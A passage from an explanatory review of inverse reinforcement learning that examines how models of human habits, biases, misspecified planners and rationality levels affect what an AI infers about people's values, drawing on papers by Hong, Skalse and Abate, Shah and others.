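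They also mention a proposal to give more weight to decisions people make after long thought, expert advice or a trial period. This would help with a smoker who keeps signing up for clinics and dropping out. It would not help much with Bob if he is in denial, because he could think for a month and still refuse treatment. The proposal also relies on the normative assumption that careful decisions reflect a person's values better than hasty ones. It is disputed whether the wants people endorse are their true ones.

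### Mixing habit with planning

The simplest formal model treats behaviour as part habit and part planning:

P(a) = h × D(a) + (1 − h) × B(a)

Here h is the share of occasions on which the person acts from habit, D is the *default policy* they follow on those occasions, and B is the Boltzmann formula. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, use this mixture for an AI that tries to increase people's ability to reach whatever goals they might have, without guessing what those goals are. They list h and D among the few "semantically loaded" parts of their model, because these reflect social norms and not just the mechanics of the world. Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), takes the whole model of human behaviour as given. Its worked examples leave out habits, and the people in them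 follow the Boltzmann formula or make occasional random slips.

An AI that did want to infer someone's goals would find that a great deal depends on h. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose someone takes cake over fruit at 80% of lunches, that their habit is always to take cake, and that β = 1. Solving the mixture for the difference in value gives

R(cake) − R(fruit) = ln[(0.8 − h) / 0.2]

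| Assumed share of habit | Cake chosen when planning | Inferred value of cake minus fruit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 40% | 67% | 0.69 |
| 60% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 33% | −0.69 |
| 75% | 20% | −1.39 |

The same lunches fit a person who prefers cake and a person who prefers fruit just as strongly. The default policy matters as much as the habit share. If the person's habit were taking fruit, a 10% habit share would raise the inferred difference to 2.08, because the person would be choosing cake in spite of the habit.

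Devaluation could in principle reveal h, the share of choices made by habit. Suppose the café announces that all the cake is stale, and the person now never chooses it when planning. Any cake they still take must come from habit, so if they take it at 40% of lunches, h is 40% and fresh cake is worth 0.69 more than fruit. But suppose that h is really 20%, and that the person doesn't mind stale cake much and still chooses it a quarter of the time when planning. They would also take cake at 40% of lunches (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25). The AI would again infer 0.69, when the true difference is 1.10. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect this mistake in the snack experiments. The calculation also assumes that the announcement leaves h unchanged, although bad news about the cake might well make people think before choosing.

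### Behaviour as a program

Another approach describes the whole routine as a short piece of code. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced ROTE, a method based on the idea that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then walking. ROTE gives a language model someone's first few moves and has it write many small Python programs that could explain them. ROTE then weights each program by its prior probability and how well it matches the observed moves, and runs the most likely programs to predict the next ones.

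Jha and colleagues tested this in a grid world where players move around walls and carry coloured blocks. ROTE predicted people's next moves about as accurately as other people did, and better than an LLM-based method that infers goals and beliefs. Its programs also transferred to new layouts when the players were scripted agents. But the human players had been asked to act out ten routines, such as patrolling the grid, which suits a method that looks for routines. Human observers predicted some tasks much better than ROTE did, including moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

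The method needs less theory about goals than inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but its designers still supply some assumptions. They tell the language model to treat the person as a simple machine that moves between a few internal states and always acts the same way in the same state, even if the person is actually planning. They also ask for short, efficient code and set how often a person may depart from the program.

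ROTE predicts people's actions but does not infer their values. A program that makes someone patrol the grid could describe a person who enjoys patrolling, hates it or doesn't care. The same is true of the rule-follower who always takes cake. Some programs contain something that looks like a goal, such as a search for the nearest green block. But a person may search for their keys every morning without valuing the search or the keys, so someone would still have to decide which parts of the code express what the person wants.

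### Rules of thumb as good use of limited thought

*Resource rationality* is the idea that people use the rules of thumb that serve them best once the cost of thinking is included. In its simplest form, each rule gets the score

expected reward from following the rule − cost of the thinking it requires

and the person uses the rule with the highest score. Gershman and colleagues make this case for habits, arguing that in many situations the saving in effort outweighs the loss of flexibility. As with the shopper who never compares phone tariffs, a repeated choice may then show only that looking for a better option seemed too much trouble.

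To use this model, a designer must specify the rules the person could have used, the cost of thinking and the range of situations in which the rule has to work. The cost of thinking is the hardest to specify, because almost any behaviour can look optimal if the designer is free to choose the costs. Suppose a commuter keeps to a route that is four minutes slower than a new one, which would take ten minutes to find with a map. Looking for it isn't worthwhile for one more trip, but over 200 trips it would save more than 13 hours. An AI that assumes resource rationality would conclude that the commuter likes the old route or hates maps, when they may never have thought to check.

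A rule of thumb can govern how someone judges results as well as how they search for them. In *Value Learning for Irrational Toy Models*, orthonormal (2017), a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, describes an agent with three separate rankings of outcomes. The agent takes an option that beats the others on at least two rankings, and chooses at random if there isn't one. Suppose the rankings, from best to worst, are cake, fruit, soup; fruit, soup, cake; and soup, cake, fruit. The agent then takes cake over fruit, fruit over soup and soup over cake, and no single reward function fits all three choices.

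The post suggests that an AI learning from such an agent should at least avoid bringing about an outcome when it could have brought about one that is better on all three rankings. Even this standard is hard to meet from choices alone. The agent always takes the option that at least two of the rankings favour, so its choices between pairs never reveal whether all three do.

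## How wrong can the model of the person be?

Every planner described so far leaves something out. For example, the hyperbolic discounting model omits habits, and the forgetting model omits false beliefs. *Misspecification* is a gap between the planner an AI assumes and how the person actually chooses, and some gap will always remain. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science.

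So it matters whether a nearly right model of how a person plans leads to nearly right conclusions about their values. If it does, each improvement to the model brings the AI closer to what people want. Otherwise, an AI could have an excellent model of how the student with the deadline plans and still be badly wrong about what the student values.

### A tiny error that ruins the inference

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The AI assumes a planner, which is a model of how the person chooses actions given a reward. It then observes some actions and picks the reward that makes them most likely. One or more unknown numbers, written θ, determine the reward, and the error is the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one. The paper measures how wrong the planner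 is by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the planner assigns exactly the right probabilities to the person's choices, and grows as the person more often takes actions to which the planner assigns low probability.

The discouraging result, Theorem 2, applies when actions vary continuously, like pressure on a pedal. For any assumed planner, any set of observed actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that tolerance of the planner in every situation and under every reward. Yet the AI's estimate of that person's θ is off by more than half the largest possible squared distance.

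Hong and colleagues illustrate this with someone who picks a number between 0 and 1, where θ near 0 means the person likes low numbers and θ near 1 means they like high ones. The person's θ is almost 0, but the AI sees them pick the number 1 once and infers that θ is about 1. The AI is wrong because people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely to pick from a narrow range of numbers around 1. The range can be so narrow that the quirk hardly changes their behaviour overall.

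Such a person is unlikely to exist, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the actions the AI happened to observe, as if someone loved pressing a pedal to 0.7312 of its travel but had no interest in pressing it to 0.7311. Hong and colleagues make much the same point about their own proof.

### A guarantee for better-behaved people

Their encouraging result, Theorem 3, is

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

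where the average covers the situations that the person actually gets into. If the planner's divergence from the person halves, so does the ceiling on the error.

The number c comes from a condition called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of an action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downwards everywhere by at least c. The curve can then have only one peak and no flat stretches, so once a rising θ has started to make an action less attractive, a further rise can't make it more attractive again. Many ordinary preferences work like this. For example, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding won't turn them towards vanilla. But Hong and colleagues found a navigation problem on a three-by-three grid that breaks the condition. Going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6.

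With unlimited data, the wrong planner at the true reward fits the person's behaviour worse than the true planner does, by exactly the KL divergence between them. No other reward can make the wrong planner fit better than the true planner and reward do, so moving from the true reward to the inferred one improves the fit by at most the KL divergence. If the curve of fit against reward bends by at least c, moving a distance d to its peak improves the fit by at least cd²/2. The guarantee follows because a small KL divergence then keeps the inferred reward close to the true one.

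For example, suppose cake is worth 1 more than fruit to someone, and β = 1. The Boltzmann formula predicts that they choose cake at 73% of lunches, but a habit raises the true figure to 82%. An AI that leaves out the habit infers that the gap in value is 1.5, a squared error of 0.25. The KL divergence between the actual and predicted choices is only about 0.02. If the AI knows that the gap lies between −2 and 2, then c is about 0.1 and the theorem gives a useful limit of 0.39 on the squared error. If the gap could be anywhere between −5 and 5, c is below 0.007 and the limit rises to about 6. When the gap is near −5 or 5, the person nearly always picks the same option, so it is hard to tell from their choices how much they prefer it.

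Hong and colleagues also worked out how large the divergence can be for particular biases. If the person discounts the future by γ* per step and the AI assumes γ̃, Corollary 5 gives

KL divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

Suppose the AI assumes a discount factor of 0.99, the true one is 0.95, there are four actions, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The bound on the divergence is 2 × 4 × 1 × 0.04 / (0.01 × 0.05) = 640, which Theorem 3 then multiplies by 2/c. This guarantees nothing, because the assumed planner gives every action enough probability to keep the divergence below about 201, whatever the person does. With discount factors of 0.5 and 0.46, which are just as far apart, the bound is only 1.2. The formula is informative about people who barely look ahead, but most of what people care about takes longer than two or three steps.

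The actual error may be well below a loose bound, so Hong and colleagues measured it in three small gridworlds. Simulated people could risk a walk past lava to a distant goal or settle for a nearer waypoint worth 1. The AI had to infer the goal's value, which was 3, from a range of 1 to 4. Some of the simulated people underestimated the 30% chance that a step would go in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. The AI assumed neither bias, but small divergences between its model of the person and the person's actual behavior still went with small errors in the value it inferred.

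Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the AI had to infer the position of the landing pad. They also recorded 10 human players, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true human. They then gave the AI a series of models of the human that mixed near-perfect play with the imitation. The more human play the mixture contained, the more accurately the AI located the pad.

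This is good evidence that the failure in Theorem 2 doesn't happen by itself. But the AI had to find only one number, and its model of the players improved by mixing in the right answer. Psychological models rarely improve that way. A researcher who adds impatience to a model that still leaves out false beliefs can't be sure the model is now closer to the person.

### Which mistakes do the damage

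Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in the assumed planner leave the AI's conclusions intact. They suppose that the AI sees unlimited behaviour and settles on a reward function that would produce exactly that behaviour under its assumed planner. They test whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one and, more strictly, whether it ranks all possible policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy is unavailable.

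They cover the three most common planners in IRL: perfect rationality, the Boltzmann formula and *maximum causal entropy*. The last describes a person who maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random. Such a person tends to avoid plans that one slip would ruin, and might choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes.

| Planner the AI assumes | When it finds the right best policies | When it ranks all policies correctly |
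|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Only if the assumption is exactly true | Never |
| Boltzmann formula | If the best actions are the ones the person takes most often, in every situation | If the person follows the Boltzmann formula, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition | If the person follows the same rule, with any weight on randomness |

The Boltzmann formula tolerates the most error. People's mistakes don't have to follow its exponential curve, as long as the best action is always the most common one. The student doesn't meet even this condition, because he or she usually goes out in the first weeks, when writing is the best action.

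The tolerance is also less useful than it seems. An AI that assumes the Boltzmann formula takes the person's most frequent action in each situation to be the best, so in the environment where it watched the person, it can only advise always taking that action. The chess models in *Transcendence* did that without inferring a reward.

With any of the three planners, a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to can produce a wrong reward. Even a nearly right discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly right reward. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2023 that it would, but disproved this in their next paper.

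*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaced the yes-or-no tests with a distance between reward functions, called STARC. The distance is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. The calculation first removes every difference that doesn't affect the ranking, such as potential-based shaping and changes of scale. A small distance guarantees that an AI that optimizes one reward function loses little reward under the other, compared with the difference between the best and worst policies.

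Skalse and Abate give an exact condition for an error to be tolerable. An AI that assumes a Boltzmann planner will infer rewards within a distance ε of the person's true rewards if and only if every possible person behaves exactly like a Boltzmann planner whose rewards are within ε of that person's own. The cake-eater with the habit meets this condition because the habit looks like a slightly stronger taste for cake. Skalse and Abate admit that the condition is hard to interpret in general, so they also examine particular errors.

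A wrong β is harmless by this measure because it only changes the scale, but a wrong discount factor can reverse which of two options is better. Suppose someone with a discount factor of 0.95 can go straight home or stop at a café on the way. Now add 95 to their reward for going to the café and subtract 100 from their reward for the walk home from there. The person's choices stay the same, because the two changes cancel (95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0). But for an AI that uses 0.99, the café trip is now worth 4 less, since 95 − 0.99 × 100 = −4. If the trip was previously better than going straight home by 3, it is now worse by 1.

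Skalse and Abate prove that something like this can happen in any environment where actions matter, however close the two discount factors are. The AI can't rule out a STARC error of nearly 0.5, which is about as bad as picking a reward function at random. They also mention that published estimates of how fast people discount the future vary fairly widely, so an AI is unlikely to have the figure exactly right.

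A wrong model of the environment does similar damage, because behaviour reveals only the average reward over an action's possible outcomes, as with the cyclist on wet and dry days. In Skalse and Abate's example, people walk on a slippery floor, where a step to the right often carries them diagonally, but the AI thinks the floor is dry. The AI can't tell someone who likes all these moves from someone who dislikes going straight right but likes the diagonals enough to compensate.

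They also show that small changes in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward under any planner that varies smoothly with the reward. This happens because people who slightly prefer cake act almost the same as people who slightly prefer fruit, but STARC treats their preferences as opposites. The errors are worrying only in proportion to the stakes. If someone hardly cares which they get, serving the wrong one does little harm.

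Even a perfectly accurate planner may not be enough, as hyperbolic discounting showed. Skalse and Abate's results on it also cover short planning horizons, where the person counts the next few steps in full and later ones not at all. If the AI plans further ahead than the person does, there are environments in which every reward function has an alternative that produces the same short-sighted behaviour but calls for different long-term plans.

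### How both results can hold

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a large error. If cake is really worth 0.1 more than fruit and the AI infers 0.1 less, Hong and colleagues' squared error is only 0.04, while Skalse and Abate's STARC distance is 1, the maximum. If the true gap is 1 and the AI infers 3, the squared error is 4 and the STARC distance is 0. The STARC distance is better for judging whether the AI would act correctly in a known environment. However, the squared error reflects how much is at stake, which matters when the AI has to weigh cake against something else.

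The two results also differ in which reward functions they cover. Skalse and Abate require the inference to work for every reward function a person might have, so a planner fails if the inference goes wrong for even one. Hong and colleagues' guarantee covers only the person's true reward and holds on average across situations and data.

The deepest difference is that Hong and colleagues assume identifiability, meaning that only one θ fits the behaviour best. They treat ambiguity as a separate problem, but their guarantee depends on its absence. Shaping a reward function doesn't change the person's choices, so if the AI considers every possible reward function, moving θ in some directions leaves the probability of every action the same. The curve is flat in those directions, so c is 0 and the bound in Theorem 3 is infinite.

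Skalse and Abate's result on discounting depends on those flat directions, because the café example is a case of shaping. The result may therefore not hold when the AI considers only a narrow family of rewards. In their example, a person gets a reward from only one kind of event, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, and assuming the wrong one does no harm. The gridworlds and Lunar Lander were narrow in a similar way, since the researchers had fixed everything about the reward except one number.

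A roughly right planner can be good enough when the AI already knows most of what the person values. In the café example, the rewards of 95 and −100 look contrived next to a preference worth 3, and they would have to be even larger if the discount factors were closer. An AI that gave such rewards a low prior probability would avoid many of the worst errors. Skalse and Abate accept that such restrictions might help if they don't exclude the true reward. Some people love starting projects and hate finishing them, and an AI that had ruled out large opposing rewards would misread them.

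### Options the person never had

An AI can also be wrong about the *choice set*, the options that were open to the person. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that such errors are catastrophic in some cases.

For example, someone loves soup, but their café has stopped serving it. Over 1,000 lunches, they choose cake 730 times and fruit 270 times. An AI that thinks soup was on the menu concludes that they turned it down every time. If they had chosen soup even once, the AI would infer, with β = 1, that they valued it ln(730), or about 6.6, less than cake. Because they never chose it, the AI infers an even lower value, which keeps falling with each further lunch.

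The opposite mistake, overlooking an option the person had, can be harmless. If the café does serve soup and the AI ignores the lunches at which the person had it, the Boltzmann formula still gives the right comparison between cake and fruit, because a third option doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the other two. Crediting people with options they lacked is therefore riskier than overlooking options they had, at least in one-off choices that fit the formula. For example, the student might never have asked for an extension because the course didn't allow one, and an AI that didn't know this could conclude that the student had no use for more time.

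### Acting on everything that fits

Most reward-learning methods pick one reward function that fits the evidence and act as though it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose keeping the whole set of reward functions that fit. For each thing the AI could do, it finds the reward in the set under which that choice would turn out worst, and then takes the choice whose worst case is least bad:

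choose x to minimise [max over all fitting R of loss(R, x)]

The AI can also use the size of that worst case to judge whether the evidence is good enough to act on. If the worst case is too large, the AI should collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

One kind of evidence the method accepts requires very little psychology. The AI assumes only that the person's behaviour falls short of the best possible by at most some total amount t. For example, suppose a person takes cake at eight of ten lunches and fruit at two, and each is worth between 0 and 1 to them. The AI does not need to know whether the fruit lunches were slips, habits or a change of mood. If t = 1, cake can be better by at most 0.5, because the person would then have lost 1 in total over the two fruit lunches. Fruit can be better by at most 0.125, because the person would then have lost 1 in total over the eight cake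 lunches. At the next lunch, serving cake risks a loss of 0.125 and serving fruit risks 0.5, so cake is the safer choice.

Lazzati and Metelli built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the related task of estimating how much someone prefers one policy to another. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint of the range consistent with the evidence, and that error is half the width of the range. In their demonstration, a simulated person called Alice values three kinds of object on a three-lane road. From six pieces of evidence, the algorithm estimated how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left. The range ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so the estimate was 0.20, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. The true value was 0.39. A method that picked any one of the rewards consistent with the evidence could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

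The guarantee is valid but weak, since a range from −0.62 to 1.02 does not show which policy Alice prefers. More evidence of the same kinds would narrow the range but could never exclude 0, because a reward function that gives 0 to everything always fits the evidence.

The method also needs a value for t, which the AI can't get from the person's choices. If t = 8 in the lunch example, either food could still be better by the full 1, so the AI has learned nothing from the ten lunches. If t is too small, the person's true reward may fall outside the set, where the guarantee doesn't apply. For the student, t would have to be at least as large as the reward lost by missing a deadline, which the AI can't know until it knows how much the student cares about deadlines.

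## Can the model of human planning be learned from data?

For all the planners described so far, a researcher decided what kind of mistake people make, such as discounting steeply or forgetting what they have seen. A wrong guess can spoil what the AI infers, so an alternative is to train a neural network to learn how people plan from examples of their behaviour. Theorem 1 rules out learning this from behaviour alone, because any reward function would then fit. A little extra information may be enough, though, and in 2019 Shah and colleagues ran the first direct test of how much is needed.

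### Two extra assumptions

In Shah and colleagues' set-up, the planner turns a reward function and a description of the environment into a policy. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Together with a preference for simple planners, this discourages explanations in which someone follows a different arbitrary rule in every maze. They call the assumption strong because people may have rules of thumb for particular tasks. For example, the student who misjudges how long a paper will take may be very good at judging how long dinner will take.

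Consistency across mazes doesn't rule out the anti-optimiser, who can hate x and plan perfectly to get it in every maze. The AI therefore also needs either to assume that the person is close to optimal or to know what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

Shah and colleagues used a network whose internal steps resemble repeated use of the Bellman equation. One can calculate how a small change to the network or to the rewards it receives would change the predicted actions, so either can be adjusted to match a person's behaviour. Adjusting the network while the rewards are fixed teaches it how the person plans, and adjusting the rewards while the network is fixed gives an estimate of what the person wanted.

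Algorithm 1 assumes the AI knows the rewards for some tasks. It learns the planner from those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in the others. Algorithm 2 assumes no known rewards. It first trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, and uses the trained network to make an initial estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour, with only the initial training to keep the planner sensible.

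The tests used 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried good or bad rewards. One simulated person planned optimally. Of the other five, two were hyperbolic discounters (one naive, one sophisticated), one was a short-sighted planner, one overestimated the chance that a step would go where intended, and one underestimated it. Each of the six also had a noisy version that chose by the Boltzmann formula, for a total of twelve simulated people.

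For each person, Algorithm 1 learned the planner from 7,000 demonstrations and inferred rewards for another 1,000. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate either an optimal or a Boltzmann planner, and used it without adapting it to the person. They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred rewards and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the resulting plans earned.

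| Method | Six people without noise | Six noisy people | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes an optimal planner | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes a Boltzmann planner | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Algorithm 1 (some rewards known) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (starts from an optimal planner) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Algorithm 2 without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
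| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both algorithms did better on average than either fixed assumption, but mostly because they didn't require knowing in advance whether the person was noisy. Where one of the fixed assumptions was right about the noise, learning usually did about as well as that assumption and sometimes slightly worse.

The noisy discounters provide better evidence that a network can learn a systematic bias. Algorithm 1, which used known rewards, earned 98.5% of the reward for the naive discounter and 98.8% for the sophisticated one, while the network that assumed a Boltzmann planner earned 77.3% and 74.5%. Algorithm 2, which assumed that the person was close to optimal, earned 75.8% and 77.0%, no clear gain over the Boltzmann assumption. Assuming near-optimal planning had let the network adapt to noise, but the network learned how these two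 people discounted only when it had known rewards.

The biases were also fairly harmless in these grids. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased person whose choices aren't noisy often ends up on the best square anyway, so an AI that assumes optimality can still identify it. This doesn't apply to the student with the deadline, who never reaches the best outcome.

### Good predictions from useless rewards

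The most instructive failure came when Shah and colleagues ran Algorithm 2 without its initialization, training the planner and the rewards together from scratch. Acting on the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum, little better than standing on an empty square. The figure was the same for all twelve people, which suggests that the inferred rewards led to the same places regardless of whom the AI had watched.

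Yet this version was the best at predicting behaviour. Shah and colleagues moved the walls, kept the rewards the same and asked each method for the person's next action. For the optimal planner, the version trained from scratch was right 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the full Algorithm 2 and 62.0% for Algorithm 1. It also predicted best for each of the other eleven people. The exact planner in the bottom row was right only 25.7% of the time for the optimal planner, although the rewards it inferred earned 98.1% of the maximum. (Several actions are often equally good in these grids, which makes high accuracy hard to reach.)

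This can happen because training checks only whether the planner and the rewards together reproduce the person's actions. Training can therefore settle on any pair that does so, including one whose reward numbers are meaningful only when used with that planner. Theorem 1 establishes that such decompositions exist, and here ordinary training produced something very like one in practice.

The result also undermines the practice of checking a value-learning system by testing how well it predicts what people do in situations it hasn't seen. Of these methods, the one that predicted best had learned almost nothing about what people wanted.

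### Did the network cost more than it gained?

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was "dwarfed" by the loss from using a neural network instead of an exact calculation. Their evidence came from tests on the optimal planner, where the exact method earned 98.1% and Algorithm 1 earned 86.9%. They give 86.2% for Algorithm 2, but their full results list that figure for a variant that alternates between training the planner and training the rewards. Training them together earned 88.5%. Using the network therefore lowered the result by about 10 or 11 percentage points.

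But the exact method's assumption was true of only one of the twelve people, the optimal planner. For the six people without noise, the exact method still did better, earning 95.8% against about 87% for the learned planners. For the six noisy people it fell to 48.1%, far below both algorithms, and for the plain Boltzmann planner it earned 8.7%. Across all twelve people it did worse than either algorithm.

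The claim therefore holds for people whose mistakes are purely systematic, but not for people whose choices are noisy. "Dwarfed" is too strong even as an average, because Algorithm 1 beat the better of the two fixed assumptions by 9.8 points with the same kind of network, about as much as using the network lowered performance. The paper doesn't compare these results with an exact planner that allows for noise. Such a planner might well have beaten both algorithms, which would have supported the paper's conclusion much better than the evidence it gives.

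All of these results came from simulated people who each supplied thousands of demonstrations. Shah and colleagues recommended a middle way between assuming a bias and learning everything from scratch, and more recent work has gone in that direction. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) takes from cognitive science the idea that people attend to only part of a scene, and estimates a person's attentional biases from their actions. The researchers combined this model with deep reinforcement learning and tested it in driving scenarios from a dataset recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. These scenarios are far more realistic than a small grid, but the drivers were still artificial agents, and the researchers chose in advance to look for attentional biases.

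### Known goals reveal beliefs, and known beliefs reveal goals

Economists have worked on a version of this problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. They infer what people want from the series of choices they make, assuming that people look ahead. Rawat and Rust list three unknowns: the person's rewards, their beliefs about what follows each action, and how much they discount the future.

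The shortage of data is much worse if the person's beliefs are also unknown. In the example with 100 states and 4 actions, the policy supplied 300 numbers for 400 unknown rewards. The beliefs add another 39,600 unknowns, because each of the 400 combinations of state and action has 100 possible next states, whose probabilities must sum to 1. To learn the rewards, the beliefs or the planning model, researchers have to assume most of the rest.

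One option is to assume the rewards and infer people's beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who choose where to aim each serve. It is reasonable to assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With that assumption and some restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs, the choice of direction at each score reveals how likely the server thinks each kind of serve is to succeed. Anderson and colleagues argue that distorted beliefs make the professionals serve less well than they could.

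This is Algorithm 1's assumption in a natural setting, and Reddy and colleagues used the same approach to learn people's mistaken ideas of how a game works. The method is good for sports, where the rules define winning. No such rules exist for the student, who might be weighing the paper against sleep, friends and a part-time job.

The other option is to fix the beliefs. Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people expect each outcome with its true probability, so a researcher can measure beliefs by recording how often each outcome occurs. The unknown rewards still outnumber the data, so the researcher must either assume that the rewards follow a formula with few unknowns or already know the reward for one "anchor" action in every state. If the researcher knows these 100 rewards and the discount factor, the other 300 rewards follow exactly. One study of people reading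 serialised fiction used giving up on the story as the anchor and assumed its reward was 0.

Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the behaviour perfectly. Their example is a trivial estimate that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If someone picks cake over fruit at 73% of lunches, the reward is −0.31 for cake and −1.31 for fruit. In this model the future is always worth 0, so it treats every plan as a series of momentary likings. By this account, the student went out in the first week because going out was nicer than writing, and the deadline had nothing to do with it.

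The assumption of rational expectations fails for a student who expects a five-week paper to take two weeks, and it is easy to make without noticing. Some newer methods are advertised as not needing a model of what follows each action, because they learn directly from records of what did follow. Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still assume rational expectations. Applied to the student, they would treat records of papers that took five weeks as though the student had expected them to take that long.

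Economists sometimes don't need a unique reward function, because some predictions are the same under every reward function that fits the data. They have also tested their models in ways that IRL researchers rarely do. In 2006 Todd and Wolpin fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would respond. This is impressive evidence that such a model can forecast behaviour under a new policy, but weaker evidence that the rewards are right, since the network trained from scratch also made the best forecasts when the walls moved.

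Rawat and Rust report that there is relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether someone chose badly because they couldn't work out the best plan or because they had a false belief.

### Measuring how reliable someone is

A more modest aim is to keep the Boltzmann formula and learn only β. Many systems instead leave β at 1 for every person and task. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this matters.

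Measuring β requires a known gap in value, so Ghosal and colleagues tell the person what to aim for. In a calibration phase, the person demonstrates a task or compares two routes according to an assigned reward function, and the AI finds the β that makes their answers most likely. It then uses that β to infer rewards it doesn't know. The simulated calibrations used only four assigned reward functions, with five answers for each.

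In the simulations, overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. For example, suppose an AI knows that a person values either cake or fruit by 1 more than the other, and thinks each is equally likely to be the favourite. The person prefers cake but absent-mindedly takes fruit. If the AI assumes β = 1, it now thinks fruit is the favourite by odds of 2.7 to 1, and a few more choices can correct it. If it assumes β = 10, the odds are 22,000 to 1. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that the probability the AI's model gives to a person's mistake under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

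Assuming too low a β is safer than assuming too high a one. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward still fits their choices at least as well as any other, whatever β the AI assumes. A low β only makes the AI take longer to become confident.

Fitting β also improved the inferred rewards for some people who don't follow the Boltzmann formula, namely short-sighted people and people who judge an experience by its most intense moment. It didn't help with people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Their fitted β varied a lot from one reward function to another, so a value measured on the calibration tasks didn't carry over. When their optimism was extreme, the Boltzmann formula came nowhere close to matching their behaviour with any reward function.

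Checking how well the formula fits doesn't reliably catch such failures. For people who discounted the future very heavily, the formula fitted well and β was stable, but the AI still did worse than one whose model included the bias. Such people behave almost the same whatever distant rewards they care about, so nearly every reward function fitted their behaviour equally well.

The right β also affects whether an AI should ask for demonstrations or comparisons. A demonstration from a reliable person is more informative than a comparison, because the person picks one route out of all the possible ones. But an unreliable person who can choose any route will often choose one from which the AI learns nothing. For a comparison, the AI can select two routes so that either answer is useful. In the simulations, comparisons were more informative when β was low, even though β was equally low for both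 types of question.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried calibration on seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The controls for the demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting β on four of the reward functions helped the AI infer the fifth from demonstrations. It made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the AI could choose which kind of feedback to request.

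The study is very small, but its direction is plausible. A more serious problem is that calibration assumes researchers can, in the authors' word, "incept" a reward function into someone's head. A person may also pursue an assigned goal with more or less care than their own. If the student is paid to write a practice essay while a researcher watches, the β estimated from it may be of little use for interpreting a paper the student writes alone.

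Calibration also can't determine what the randomness means. Economists use the same formula as IRL researchers but interpret it differently. In their models, the person always picks the best option, and choices look random only because the observer can't see everything that affects the person's tastes that day. Someone who takes fruit at 27% of lunches may be choosing it by mistake or may want fruit on those days. An assistant should serve cake every day if it assumes mistakes, but should ask what the person wants if it assumes changing tastes. The lunches are the same in both cases, so the choice between these interpretations is a normative assumption within a formula that most engineers would regard as purely technical.

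### Indifference or inattention?

A single β also assumes that people are equally careful about everything. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot could conclude that the laptop doesn't matter, or that the person had no attention to spare for it.

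Merker and colleagues give each feature of the task its own β, so that the probability of a movement τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + …)

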